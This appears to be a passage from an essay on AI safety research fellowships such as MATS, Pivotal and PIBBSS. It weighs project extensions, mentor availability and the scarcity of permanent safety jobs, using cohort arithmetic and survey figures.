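If one idea in ten is good, the 3.4 people will have an average of 0.34 good ideas between them, and the ten fellows will have one. If the funder can always recognise a good idea, an average of 0.92 good ideas will get a further year. This is slightly less than one because the fellows may have more than two good ideas. If the funder recognises only half of the good ideas, the average falls to 0.49, which is still more than the 0.34 from giving everyone a year.

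This is a strong argument for starting with a short project, if good projects can continue. But it depends on programmes being selective about which projects they extend, and MATS and Pivotal now extend most of the projects whose fellows apply. They may be right to, since their fellows have already passed a demanding admissions process and three months is often too short to judge an idea. A programme that extends nearly everyone gives fellows time to go deeper, but gains little from testing their ideas first.

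### Are there enough mentors?

Longer projects also keep mentors busy for longer. Ryan Kidd has defended MATS's approach partly by arguing that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with "a scarce group of mentors".

Willing mentors are less scarce than they were. In 2023, MATS turned away only about two people who offered to mentor. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor that summer, and the cohort had 57 mentors for its 98 fellows. Some of the other applicants may have been unsuitable, so the number of good mentors could still limit the programme.

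Extensions can greatly increase the number of fellows who need mentoring at once, because cohorts overlap. Suppose MATS takes 98 fellows every four months and 75 of each cohort continue. On average, about 68 people will be in the main phase at any time. Another 113 will be on extensions if these last six months, or 225 if they last a year. If mentors spent as much time with each extension fellow as with each new one, they would need 2.7 to 4.3 times as many hours as for the main phase alone.

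Mentors meet extension fellows less often, so the real increase is smaller. Residents should need even less help, and MATS involves advisors mainly at admission and reviews.

Longer funding can also produce mentors. PIBBSS argued that its programmes would relieve the mentor shortage by creating new research leaders, and noted that Adam Shai, then an affiliate, was about to take on MATS scholars. Liokumovich, the mathematician who joined the 2024 fellowship, planned to direct his own students towards the subject. Both were experienced academics when they arrived. A new graduate would probably take several years to reach that point, so the benefit comes late for anyone who expects transformative AI soon.

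### Would more permanent posts help more?

Fellows who get extra months may still have no job when those months end. Almost all of the 16 respondents to the survey at the end of MATS's 2024 extension hoped to join an existing safety organisation. Five months later, only about 17% of those who responded had found work at an established one, and the same share had no job. MATS attributed this partly to there being fewer safety positions than people who wanted them.

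Some fellowship applicants may really be looking for jobs. Kidd wrote that MATS accepted about 15% of applicants at the time, and that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options. Some already had experience in AI safety research. The residency's Bridge track is open to MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", so some people will use it to fill the gap between a fellowship and a job.

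The evidence on jobs is from 2024 and covers few people, and AI companies have grown a lot since then. MATS's more recent retention rates of 75% to 80% also suggest that most alumni eventually find work. But if jobs are scarce, that would explain why people take second fellowships, and a longer fellowship would only postpone their job search.

Creating more posts requires senior researchers as well as money. The managers MATS interviewed in late 2025 had too few people who could supervise juniors, which limits how many juniors they can hire. A residency could help if some residents go on to lead teams, but it creates at most 30 new posts a year, all temporary.

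A permanent post helps a research line only if the employer wants the line to continue, as Anthropic did with Cunningham's work. Researchers can instead found an organisation around the line, as those behind Timaeus and Simplex did. Both have since joined larger organisations, Timaeus as part of Resolution and Simplex as part of Astera. The Incubation track is meant to produce more organisations like Timaeus and Simplex.

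Most fellows will never found an organisation, and their employers could give them more time more cheaply. If Ines's employer let her spend one day a week on the third model for a year, she would have nearly 400 hours for it, compared with the 40 she had left at the end of her fellowship.
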